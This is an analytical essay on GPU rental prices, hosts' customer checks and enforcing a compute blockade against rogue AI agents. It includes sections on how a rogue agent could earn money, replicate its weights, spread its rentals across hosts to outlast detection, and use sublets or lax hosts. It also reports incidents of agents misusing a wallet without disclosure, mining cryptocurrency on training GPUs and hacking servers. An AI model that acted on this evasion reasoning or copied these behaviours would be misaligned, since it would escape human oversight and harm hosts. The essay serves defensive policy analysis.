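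In an illustrative case, a host charges $2 for a GPU-hour that costs $0.20 to run. An unchecked renter brings in $1.70 after the running cost and a 5% payment loss of $0.10. A checked customer also brings in $1.70, because the check costs $0.10, the same as the payment loss it prevents. Refusing the unchecked renter therefore costs the host $1.70 multiplied by the chance that nobody else rents the hour.

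If a checked customer has a 50% chance of turning up (*u* = 0.5), the host would refuse only if the expected penalty were at least $0.85 per GPU-hour. If a checked customer is almost certain to turn up (*u* = 0.98), an expected penalty of about $0.03 is enough.

The next table repeats the calculation for other prices.

| Chance of a checked customer (*u*) | Penalty needed at $1 | Penalty needed at $2 | Penalty needed at $3 |
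|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.40 | $0.85 | $1.30 |
| 0.8 | $0.19 | $0.34 | $0.49 |
| 0.98 | $0.06 | $0.03 | under $0.01 |

A low price by itself makes it easier for a host to refuse a customer, because the host gives up less rent. Idle capacity has a larger effect, usually in the opposite direction. When a host is nearly sold out at $3, a penalty of less than a cent is enough to deter it from accepting a customer it should refuse. If the price falls to $1 and the host has only an even chance of finding a customer, the penalty has to be $0.40.

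The chance *u* also differs from utilisation, because it can be close to zero even when most of a host's GPUs are rented. Suppose customers have rented 60 of a host's 100 GPUs. If the host rents eight more to an unchecked renter, it still has 32 spare. It loses a checked customer only if demand jumps by more than 32 GPUs, so *u* is close to zero and the penalty needed is close to $1.70. By this reasoning, checks should weaken as soon as a host regularly has a few spare GPUs, and a deeper glut should weaken them only a little further. Only a nearly complete shortage, like that of early 2026, would make it cheap to refuse unchecked renters.

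An expected penalty of $0.85 per GPU-hour comes to about $60,000 for a node of eight GPUs rented for a year, or about 70,000 GPU-hours. If one such rental in a thousand led to a fine, the fine would have to be about $60 million. A host with 64 nodes would have paid $25.6 million for its GPUs at Cheah's price of $50,000 per installed H100, which is less than half of that fine. A company cannot lose more than it has, which limits how far fines can deter a small host with idle capacity. With *u* at 0.98, a fine of $2.4 million would be enough.

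Payment losses can also deter a host. Even with no penalty, the nearly full host in the example would refuse unchecked renters if it expected to lose more than about 7% of their payments, while the host with an even chance of another customer would accept losses of up to 47%. A shortage should therefore make hosts stricter about stolen cards, but this would not stop a rogue agent that paid in advance with money nobody could claim back.

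### Asking the renter for documents

The formula leaves out a third choice, checking the renter who is already there. Most honest renters would presumably answer a few questions. Suppose nine in ten stay and pass the check. With *u* at 0.5, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile then falls from $0.85 to less than $0.09, because the host risks losing only one renter in ten.

A rogue agent may be the one in ten, but the host doesn't know that in advance, so it has to choose one policy for everyone. Asking every customer for documents costs much less than the original formula suggests. This is a reason to expect only a modest effect from oversupply, unless many honest customers leave when asked. More of them probably do leave when GPUs are plentiful, because another host can give them a machine right away, which almost no other host could have done in March 2026.

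The check need not cost much. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC*, a questionnaire for buyers of high-performance computing, takes about 15 minutes. Buyers list company details, anyone who owns 25% or more, the intended use and a person who can legally certify the answers. If an employee who costs $100 an hour spent another 15 minutes reviewing the form, that would add $25. Spread over the rental of an eight-GPU node, this is $0.13 per GPU-hour for one day and less than half a cent for a month. The cost of checking therefore matters mainly for very short rentals.

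### What else the formula omits

A host with a few large customers also has a reputation to protect. An AI laboratory might not renew a contract worth millions if it learned that its host had rented machines to a rogue agent. A small host that rents single nodes to strangers has less to lose, though a marketplace might remove it.

Loan terms may require a host to follow certain rules, and the law may forbid some rentals. *L* could include both, but people do not treat every legal duty as a financial cost. Some owners will refuse a rental because it is illegal, even if they would almost certainly get away with it.

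The formula also assumes that the host decides separately on each renter, but in practice a host uses the same sign-up process for years. A sales manager negotiating a contract can ask fewer questions in a month of weak sales, while the questions on a web form stay the same until someone changes them.

### Lenient emissions tests in New York

Other industries offer some evidence on whether businesses relax their checks when they need customers. In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive emissions, and a garage that fails a car risks losing the car owner's repair business. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

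Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals passed more cars. For each of the 11,423 garages, they counted the competitors within 0.2 miles (roughly two city blocks). They compared pass rates after allowing for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so this increase equals a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 cars passed over four years because of local competition. The first rival seems to have had about three times the effect of the average one.

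A higher pass rate does not prove that anyone cheated, so the study looked for patterns that honest testing would not explain. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. Cars built before 2001 were easier to pass fraudulently, because the rules let a test go ahead with more of the car's self-checks incomplete. A mechanic could erase the stored faults and test the car before they reappeared. Competition raised pass rates for these older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.

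New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of about 0.29 points in a new garage's pass rate, compared with 0.07 for an established one. New garages had few regular customers, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. A new neocloud with debt and empty servers seems to be in a very similar position, so the result for new garages is probably the most useful of these for judging GPU hosts.

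But the state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage could not attract customers with a discount, so leniency was one of the few ways it could compete. A GPU host with idle machines can charge less, as hosts did in 2024 and 2025. Every owner of a failing car also wants a lenient test, whereas most people who rent GPUs would save only a little time if the host skipped its checks.

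Bennett and colleagues also measured the number of rivals, not idle capacity, and one can change without the other. The number of GPU hosts that SemiAnalysis tracked rose while rents were falling, and there is no reason to think it fell when rents recovered. If having more rivals makes businesses lenient, GPU hosts may have been as lenient in March 2026 as in October 2025. Bennett and colleagues say they cannot be sure competition caused the leniency, partly because garages choose where to open.

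CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries, and concludes that competition deters misconduct. This result and the one on emissions testing can both be right, because a customer gains nothing when a supplier's workers get hurt, while the owner of a dirty car gains a great deal from a false pass. Most GPU rental customers care little about how strict the checks are, but the few who care most are the ones a host should worry about.

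### Cheap domain names and phishing

Registrars sell internet domain names, and criminals buy many of them for phishing, luring people to fake websites to steal their passwords. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, funded a study of where these criminals prefer to buy. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) examined 14,474 domains that phishers had registered through 31 registrars and that appeared on lists of known phishing sites between August 2023 and January 2024. They compared the number of phishing domains for each pairing of registrar and domain ending, such as .com or .top, while allowing for prices, payment methods, checks and free services.

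| Feature of the registrar or domain ending | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Accepts bank transfers | 74% fewer |
| Software can create accounts or register domains | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Confirms email or phone number before the sale | 70% fewer |

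In their summary, Nosyk and colleagues give the 49% figure as the effect of cutting the registration fee by a dollar, but it applies only to advertised discounts. The price itself has a much smaller effect. Some registrars offered discounts for bulk purchases, so discounts may also have attracted phishers for reasons other than price.

The researchers also compared the phishing domains with about 15,400 ordinary ones. In this comparison, price no longer made a clear difference, presumably because cheap names attract honest customers as well. But the odds of a domain being malicious were still about 19% lower where restrictions applied. So checks seem to put off criminals more than other customers, although the gap is smaller than the 63% in the first comparison suggests.

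The findings on customer behaviour carry over best to GPU hosts. Someone who wants to avoid questions will look for a seller who doesn't ask any, and even a simple email or phone check seems to send some of them elsewhere. An AI agent would probably also prefer a host that lets software open an account. But Nosyk and colleagues studied where phishers register domains, not whether registrars drop their checks when business is poor.

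Domain names offer an indirect hint that spare capacity alone does not make sellers careless. A registrar can sell one more name without turning away another customer, so its *u* in the formula is always close to zero. Registrars still seem to vary in strictness, since 26 of the 31 sent an email that the customer had to confirm, but only six made sure that a phone number worked.

ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the percentages are correlations and do not show that any one feature causes abuse. It gives the example of Denmark's .dk and China's .cn, which both require identity checks, though .dk has little abuse and .cn remains among the most abused domain endings. Checks on .cn had seemed to work earlier. Nosyk and colleagues recount that spammers moved to other endings when the Chinese registry began demanding documents, but the registry also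 raised its minimum price from about $0.15 to $10 at the time, so the document requirement may not have been the only cause.

### Shell companies without an identity check

A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can hold a bank account and sign contracts. International rules require firms that set up such companies to find out who the real owner is. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this by posing as 21 fictitious consultants and sending 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need.

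Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification, and another 26% asked for less than the certified photo identification that the rules require. Most of the firms that never replied also ignored a harmless follow-up message, so their silence was probably not a refusal of suspicious customers.

The researchers varied the emails at random, so this study is better evidence of cause and effect than the other two. One version offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. Among firms outside the separate American sample, the share of all enquiries in which the firm insisted on certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2% with this offer. The share in which the firm offered a company with no identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, a change small enough to be chance. Findley and colleagues conclude that money can persuade a significant proportion of firms to break the rules, but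 in this test it seems to have persuaded some to accept weaker documents rather than to stop asking for documents.

This suggests that a GPU host in need of money might first make its checks less thorough, for example by accepting a scanned document where it used to call the company. But the premium came on top of the normal fee, and the researchers did not know which firms were short of work, so they did not test what a firm does when its alternative is to earn nothing.

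When emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure rules, offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of enquiries. Emails that only explained the international standard made no clear difference. The firm's location mattered even more. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer without identification, but only about eight in rich countries. Several countries that license and inspect these firms had nearly perfect compliance records.

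Like registrars, firms that set up companies can usually take on one more customer without losing another. Yet some ran full checks on customers and others ran none, and supervision seems to explain a good part of the difference. In the formula, *u* was low everywhere, while *L* varied a lot between countries.

Research from the same programme also shows that checks can change little over time. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of enquiries, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, although governments had tightened their ownership rules between the two rounds. The researchers treat the decline as tentative because they approached a different and larger pool of firms the second time. In both rounds, firms hardly adjusted their checks to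 the risk a customer posed. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes similar results from a related test of banks.

A business that treats an obviously risky customer much like a safe one is probably following a routine rather than weighing costs and penalties each time. If GPU hosts behave similarly, a few months of idle servers may not change their checks much.

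### Did GPU hosts change their checks?

The best test would compare what the same hosts asked of new customers in October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts were cheapest, with what they asked in March 2026, when many hosts had sold out. Researchers could make this kind of comparison with the method of *Global Shell Games*, sending hosts ordinary-looking requests for a single node and recording which documents they want. It would be worth doing this now, while prices are slipping, and again in the next shortage.

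Hosts became choosier in at least one way in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that they wanted longer contracts and more money up front. These demands protect a host's income, but they don't help it learn who the customer is. A front company with enough cash could have met both. The demands might even replace some checks, since a host that has been paid up front has less reason to look into a customer's finances.

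Some of the largest neoclouds also stopped renting out single nodes during the shortage. That would have kept out any rogue agent, student or small startup that wanted only one node. A strict check would have had the same effect on the agent, but this policy did not require the neoclouds to learn anything about their customers. A drop in rentals to unknown people during a shortage is therefore poor evidence that hosts were checking more carefully.

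The clearest change in 2024 and 2025 was that owners of underused clusters turned to marketplaces and auctions to find customers. This could have weakened the average customer check even if no host or marketplace changed its policy, because owners knew less about the renters they found there. The size of the effect depends on how carefully the marketplaces checked renters.

The most definite tightening of customer checks came from the American export rule of November 2026. It arrived while Blackwell rents were falling, so some hosts abroad will have started asking who owned their customers just as their GPUs were becoming harder to rent out. Oversupply may still have weakened their checks, since the same hosts might have asked even more in a shortage. But the timing suggests that a change in the law can easily outweigh a change in the market, at least for the customers the law covers.

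### The case that small hosts never checked much

A simpler explanation for weak checks is that small hosts use self-service sign-up, whether demand is high or low, because it is cheap. A host with ten servers may have no one to read passport scans. When its GPUs sell out, it lists none as available and keeps the same sign-up form.

The formula supports this explanation if the expected penalty is very small. With a penalty of zero, the host in the example accepts the unchecked renter whether *u* is 0.5 or 0.98. Idle capacity changes the host's decision only if the penalty is between $0.03 and $0.85 per GPU-hour, because the host never checks below that range and always checks above it.

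For most small rentals, the expected penalty has probably been near or below the bottom of that range. American hosts had no duty to verify their AI customers when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, and the November export rule does not cover an agent acting through a company with no link to the listed countries. A host that unknowingly rented to such an agent might face a complaint or a lawsuit, but the expected cost would probably be less than a few cents an hour.

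Emissions testing provides a parallel here too. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Inspectors seem to have already had ways of passing cars, and to have used them as the new limits required. This kind of leniency can occur without a slump in business.

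The two explanations probably apply to different rentals. The constant-weakness explanation fits self-service sign-up better, because a web form leaves little room for judgement. A salesperson negotiating a contract has more discretion, and might accept a vague account of the customer's business when half the cluster is idle. Oversupply is therefore most likely to weaken checks at mid-sized neoclouds that rent out a few dozen nodes at a time by contract. A rogue agent that wanted one node would more likely use a web form, where the questions may depend little on the state of the market.

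Oversupply could matter more under a weakly enforced law than it does with no law. If governments required identity checks for small accounts but seldom enforced the rule, the expected penalty for skipping them might rise from almost nothing to a few tens of cents. A busy host would then find it worthwhile to comply, while a host with many idle GPUs might not.

### Sublets in a shortage

A shortage may also push renters towards people who barely check who they rent to. Anyone a neocloud turned away in early 2026, because it had no space or because they lacked documents, had reason to look for an existing customer willing to sublet part of a cluster.

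A startup that sublets three nodes would have to design its checks from scratch and spread the cost over very few rentals, so its *v* may be much higher than a neocloud's. It could be selective, because plenty of people wanted those nodes. But with almost no expected penalty, it would gain little by learning more about a subtenant who had already paid.

Sublets offset some of the benefit of a shortage, but probably not all of it, because the agent still has to outbid other customers for fewer GPUs. People also sublet when GPUs are plentiful, as SF Compute's founders did. The person subletting then needs the deal more than the tenant does, while the reverse is true in a shortage.

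### Hosts with loans to repay

An indebted host may fear losing its lenders more than it fears leaving GPUs unrented. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, notes that neoclouds have funded their growth with debt and investors' money, and that it remains unclear how many will become profitable. A host in that position needs lenders to refinance its loans and fund its next servers, and they could refuse after a scandal over a rogue agent.

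A rough calculation shows how strong this fear could be. In the example with *u* at 0.5, a host gains about $4,900 by accepting an unchecked renter on one node for a month. Suppose the owners have put $5 million of their own money into the business and would lose it all if the lender withdrew. They should then refuse the renter if they think the chance that the rental will lead the lender to withdraw is above about one in a thousand. That is a small chance, so a cautious owner might well refuse. But the fear only deters owners who believe that the lender would find out and would care.

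The calculation changes for a host that expects to miss its next loan payment. Its owners have probably lost their $5 million already, so the threat of losing it doesn't deter them, while another month's rent might keep the business going. Bennett and colleagues noticed a similar tension in new garages, which had fewer established customers to lose if the state suspended them but were also less likely to survive a fine. Debt may therefore make most hosts more careful but the most desperate ones less careful, and those hosts are also likely to have the most idle GPUs.

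## What cheaper and idle GPUs give a rogue AI agent

An AI agent that gets past a host's checks still has to pay for the GPUs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described how an agent might do this in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The agent would earn money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power. It would then copy its own weights onto the new machines, and these copies could earn money to pay for more.

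METR did not require that the agent could escape from its developer, because somebody might already have leaked or stolen the weights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's 2024 work, adds that the agent would have to adapt to obstacles and security measures. It also predicts a kind of natural selection, in which copies that earn more and hide better replace the others.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, reduce the agent's survival to two conditions. Its expected income has to cover its costs, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts, and it has to start new copies faster than people shut them down. Low rents help it cover its costs, while idle GPUs mainly help it replace lost copies.

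### What $10,000 a day will rent

Suppose an agent spends $10,000 a day renting H100s, which is about $417 an hour or $3.65 million a year. The table uses SemiAnalysis's composite index up to March 2026 and the two October 2026 prices from EconoTimes.

| Date | Price used | Per GPU-hour | H100s for $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Composite index | $6.62 | 63 |
| October 2025 | Composite index | $2.84 | 147 |
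| March 2026 | Composite index | $2.82 | 148 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | 152 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 | 118 |

The same money rented 2.3 times as many H100s in October 2025 as in late 2023. A model with 70 billion weights needs two H100s, so the agent could have run 31 copies in late 2023 and 73 in October 2025. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need two linked nodes, so the agent could have run three copies in late 2023 and nine in October 2025.

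Much of this gain came from the end of the 2023 panic. SemiAnalysis's on-demand series starts in the second quarter of 2024 at $3.90 per GPU-hour, when $10,000 a day would have rented 107 H100s. By October 2025, on-demand prices were $2.20 to $3.00, and the same budget would have rented 139 to 189, only 1.3 to 1.8 times as many.

One-year contracts were cheaper still. At the October 2025 midpoint of $1.70 per GPU-hour, the budget would have covered 245 H100s. But the usual 25% advance payment would have been about $912,000, or three months of the agent's income. If the host discovered that its customer was a rogue AI agent and cancelled, the agent might lose that money as well as the GPUs.

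The agent would also need someone to sign a rental contract. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents that buy and sell things, notes that identity rules assume a human account holder. It suggests that whoever deploys an agent should pass the identity checks and link their legal identity to the agent. A rogue agent has no lawful operator to do this, and a new front company has no credit history. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to depend on services that accept cryptocurrency, which already exist for cloud computing and access to AI models. The price that matters to a rogue agent is therefore the on-demand price at hosts willing to rent to it, which no index measures.

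### Living on its own income

A fall in rents can help an agent even more if it pays its rent from its earnings. Suppose an agent on one node earns $800 a day. In late 2023 the node would have cost $1,271 a day, and the agent would soon have run out of money. At $2.84 per GPU-hour the node costs $545 a day, leaving the agent $255. After a little more than two days it can pay for the first day of a second node. At the October 2026 advertised price of $3.53, this would take more than five days.

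The second copy probably wouldn't earn another $800, because the copies would compete for the same freelance jobs or the same fraud victims. Still, if an agent's income is close to its rent, a modest change in GPU prices could determine whether it grows or runs out of money.

Real agents have reportedly earned much less. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the October 2025 index price, a node cost $3,817 a week. $200 would cover that only if the rent fell to $0.15 per GPU-hour, roughly the host's electricity cost.

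Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the work. Models have improved a lot since then, so that figure is probably out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, and estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to do tasks lasting weeks. By 2026, agents at AI companies were completing some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Progress on those projects was easy to check, and the agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary might do. An agent that supports itself through fraud and hides from its hosts would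 need all three.

Some agents might not need to rent GPUs. If an inference provider already sells access to the model an agent is based on, the agent can pay for that access instead. This is cheap because many customers share each GPU. Qu and colleagues report that MiniMax, an AI developer, puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 a week, which even the blogging agent could have paid. However, the provider can cut the agent off, and a reputable one would not offer a stolen model.

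### Cheaper GPUs or better models?

A 2.3-fold gain over about two years means rents fell by roughly a third each year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND analysis, explains that the cost of reproducing an AI capability also tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. If better models did the same work with half as many GPUs each year, an agent would get four times as much work from each GPU after two years. With the lower rent as well, each dollar would buy about nine times as much work.

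The yearly halving is an assumption, but it seems cautious given how fast models are improving. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold in two years. However, task length measures ability rather than cost, and the finding describes the best models, which an agent may not be able to obtain or afford to run. A task that takes 64 times as long is also not necessarily worth 64 times as much, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 2.3-fold gain from rents.

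Even so, better models almost certainly matter more. Cheaper GPUs let an agent run more copies, but a model that can't finish a freelance job won't cover its rent by attempting twice as many. A better model could turn a loss into a profit at the same rent.

Better models also have a more lasting effect than lower GPU prices. By May 2026, the price of one-year H100 contracts had regained most of what it had lost since 2023, but anyone who has downloaded a better open-weight model can keep using it through the next shortage. In Sytsma's framework, falling costs steadily increase the number of people with a reason to acquire a capability, and some of them might deliberately release an agent.

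### When money cannot buy GPUs

According to the composite index, an agent with $10,000 a day could have rented one more H100 in March 2026 than in October 2025. But it might not have found any available, because on-demand H100s had sold out.

The agent could have tried to outbid other customers for spot capacity. At the $14 per GPU-hour that some were paying Amazon for B200s, its budget would have covered about 30 of them. But Amazon can take spot machines back, and Jeong and colleagues found that spot H100s were available less than a third of the time in one region that March.

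A GPU shortage does the most harm to an agent that keeps losing machines. Suppose an agent rents 18 nodes from 18 different hosts, and each host notices the problem and ends the rental after 30 days on average. The agent then loses about three nodes every five days. When many GPUs are idle, it can replace each one within a day, and its only limit is money. If it can find only one new node a week, it shrinks to about four nodes, however much money it has, because at that size it loses nodes about as fast as it finds them.

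Quicker detection can offset an oversupply of GPUs. If hosts detected the agent's rentals after three days instead of 30, the agent would need six new rentals a day to keep its 18 nodes.

An agent that was already renting GPUs when a shortage began could keep renting them, as other customers did in early 2026, for as long as its hosts let it. A shortage would therefore do more to stop a new agent from growing than to remove an established one.

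When GPUs are plentiful, the agent can also spread its rentals across more hosts. If it rents one node from each of 18 hosts, each host sees an account spending about $545 a day, and losing one account removes less than 6% of the agent's computing power. This works if each copy of the agent fits on a single node. If a copy needs two linked nodes, the agent has to rent both in the same place. Training a large model across many hosts would be very slow.

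Spreading out also makes the agent more likely to get caught, because each new account could expose it. If each sign-up had a 10% chance of exposing the agent, 18 sign-ups would have about an 85% chance of exposing it at least once. How much that hurts the agent depends on whether the host that catches it tells the other 17.

### What agents have done so far

There seems to be no public report of a rogue agent renting or paying for GPUs in 2026. In the closest cases, agents bought other kinds of computing with their owners' money or used computing power without paying for it.

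In February an agent called Molty21 used bitcoin to rent a virtual server and buy access to an AI model, then set up a second agent on the server, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*. The company that sold the model access said it was its first documented sale to an agent acting by itself. Most of the story comes from the agent's owner, Roland Bewick, and the second agent did marketing for the company whose bitcoin wallet Molty21 had used, so the story had some publicity value. Molty21 was not rogue, but if the account is accurate, an agent can already complete such a purchase without human help.

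*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May an agent ran up a $6,531 Amazon bill in 24 hours while scanning a hobby network. The agent rented five large machines, without GPUs, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Its operator had set no spending limit, and Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. At $2.84 per GPU-hour, the original $6,531 would have rented a node of H100s for about 12 days. The agent used its operator's account, so the case doesn't show whether an agent could open its own.

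In a case from June, an OpenAI model in training paid a network fee with test currency from a wallet it had no permission to use, and did not disclose this, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The currency had no value outside testing, and the model did not use it to rent a machine.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took computing power instead of buying it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that they earned nothing and held no funds. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and used another customer's machine on a different platform. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes controlled tests in which agents spread by breaking into computers. An agent that can do this reliably has less reason to care about GPU rental prices.

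Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an AI agent called ROME in a December 2025 paper. The agent used GPUs meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity, which the researchers saw as a side effect of training, not a plan to become independent.

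ITWeb argues that making a self-supporting agent no longer takes research, only buying the parts, which are all already for sale. That may be right about payments and servers, but it is less convincing about income. Qu and colleagues think such agents could appear soon, but they still find only limited evidence that an agent can support itself for long.

No rogue AI agent is known to have rented a GPU, but this is weak evidence that none has. People notice theft and enormous bills because they lose money. A host whose customer runs a model on one node and pays on time has no particular reason to investigate, let alone report an incident.

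## Whether oversupply makes a compute blockade harder to enforce

Suppose the organisers of a compute blockade ask 200 hosts, roughly the number SemiAnalysis tracks, to stop renting to rogue AI agents. If each host independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all 200 comply is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and on average ten hosts would fail to comply. Even if each host had a 99% chance of complying, the chance of full compliance would be only 13%.

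This overstates the difficulty of a blockade because it counts a host with ten servers the same as Amazon. The 84 providers that SemiAnalysis rated have about 95% of the market. If all 84 complied and a fifth of the other 125 defected, 25 hosts would be outside the blockade, with about 1% of the market between them.

The damage from a 1% leak depends on how many of those GPUs are unrented. The table assumes a world market of one million rentable GPUs, a round number used for illustration.

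| Share of GPUs at defecting hosts | Free GPUs in a glut (20% idle) | Free GPUs in a shortage (1% idle) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 |

An agent with $10,000 a day could rent roughly 120 to 150 H100s at October 2026 prices. In the glut, it could find all of them even if defectors had only 0.1% of the market. In the shortage, it would find only ten with the same share, and it could run a full node only if eight of those were in the same server. A leaky blockade could therefore limit how large rogue agents grow, although it would not keep all of them off rented GPUs. In this example, oversupply raises that limit by a factor of 20.

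The calculation also assumes that hosts decide independently, but many share suppliers and have similar lenders. At the opposite extreme, all 200 hosts follow one supplier's instructions, and there is a 95% chance that it tells them to comply. Each host is as reliable as before, but there is now a 95% chance that all of them comply and a 5% chance that they all defect. If the hosts are of equal size, 5% of GPUs leak on average in both cases. With independent hosts the leak is nearly always close to 5%, while with a single supplier in charge it is usually zero and occasionally includes every GPU.

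Real hosts are somewhere in between. Some would also break the blockade by accident, by renting to a front company they had no reason to suspect.

### What a host gains by defecting

When other hosts refuse a rogue agent, the host that accepts it can charge more. The agent from the previous section, which earned $800 a day on one node, could pay up to $4.17 per GPU-hour before it lost money, 47% more than the October 2025 index price of $2.84.

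Whether a host needs that premium depends on what else it could do with the GPUs. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $0.20 to run, the agent pays in advance, and the host expects defection to cost it $1 per GPU-hour in penalties. The earlier formula for customer checks then gives the lowest price the host would accept from the agent.

| State of the market | Going price | Chance of another customer | Lowest price accepted from the agent |
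|---|---|---|---|
| Glut | $2 | close to 0 | $1.20 |
| Some idle GPUs | $2 | 0.5 | $2.05 |
| Shortage | $3 | 0.98 | $3.85 |

The host would accept the agent even at a discount in the glut, but in the shortage the host would want $0.85 more than anyone else was paying. The agent could barely afford that, and would have only $61 a day left to spend on growing, compared with $416 if it paid the going price of $2 in the glut.

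The organisers of the blockade would need to threaten a larger penalty in a glut. To stop a host from renting to an agent that offers $4.17 per GPU-hour, they need an expected penalty of about $1.32 per GPU-hour in the shortage and $3.97 in the glut. For one node over a year, that is about $93,000 in the shortage and $278,000 in the glut. If they caught only one defector in a hundred, the fines would have to be about $9 million and $28 million. A host with 64 nodes of H100s would have paid about $26 million for them, so it could pay the $9 million fine by selling its nodes, but not the $28 million fine.

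In late November 2026, the H100 market was probably closest to the middle row. Most reports that month gave no H100 price, but josiahwaters (2026), a financial newsletter writer, put Ornn's index at $3.19, down 4.2% in a month, and the cheapest H100 on offer at $1.80.

The premium for renting to rogue agents shrinks as more hosts defect from the blockade, because the hosts compete for the same agents. A single defector could charge close to $4.17, but ten would undercut one another. This limits how many hosts would defect for the money, but it also lets the agents rent compute for less.

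A blockade also requires hosts to end rentals already under way. During the shortage of early 2026, a host that evicted an agent would have found another customer almost immediately. In a glut, the node might sit empty for a month, and at $2 per GPU-hour the host would lose about $10,000 after running costs.

A shortage lets hosts pick their customers, but it also lets those customers sublet at a profit. A company that signed a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 could have charged an agent more than twice as much the following March. The blockade's organisers might have agreements with 200 hosts, but they would have none with the hosts' thousands of customers and probably no list of them. Hosts could forbid subletting but would struggle to enforce the ban.

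But tenants also have spare GPUs in a glut, and may rent them out for even less than a host would. Sublets therefore help rogue agents get around a blockade in both a glut and a shortage, and a shortage probably still makes the blockade easier to enforce.

### Firms that many hosts depend on

Rather than watch 200 hosts, organisers could work through the firms that hosts rely on for customers, money, chips and buildings.

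| Firm | What it can see | What it can cut off | Likely effect of a glut on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU marketplace | Renters' accounts, payments and machines | A host's listings or a renter's account | Stronger over small hosts, but it also wants more rentals |
| Payment firm | How much the host takes by card, and from which cards | Card payments | Stronger over hosts that are short of cash |
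| Lender | The host's accounts and large contracts | New loans, and existing ones if the terms allow | Stronger over healthy hosts, weaker over failing ones |
| Nvidia | Its own sales and what its partners report | New chips and financial backing | Weaker over hosts with idle GPUs, stronger over those that need backing |
| Data-centre landlord | The host and its electricity use | Space and power | Weaker if no other tenant wants the space |

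A marketplace is the closest of these to the renter, and it can apply one rule to every host that lists there. Small hosts with no sales staff depend on it even more during a glut. But a marketplace normally earns money only when somebody rents a machine, so one with thousands of idle listings has some of the same reasons as an idle host to be lenient with renters.

Payment firms know little about what a host's customers run, but they could stop the host from taking cards. That would seriously harm a host whose customers sign up on a web form. It would matter much less to a host that earns most of its income from contracts paid by bank transfer, or to one that takes cryptocurrency.

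josiahwaters relays a remark on a Bloomberg podcast that GPU lenders who advanced 80% of a chip's value in the summer of 2026 now want to stop at 50 to 60%. To buy a $50,000 H100, a host would have to put up $20,000 to $25,000 of its own money instead of $10,000. Lenders this selective could easily make compliance with a blockade a condition of the loan. But a host can repay a loan with rent from a rogue agent as well as with any other rent, so if the host is close to default, a lender that insists on the blockade may reduce its own chance of repayment. Lenders would probably enforce the condition on a struggling host only if they had a legal duty to do so or feared a lawsuit.

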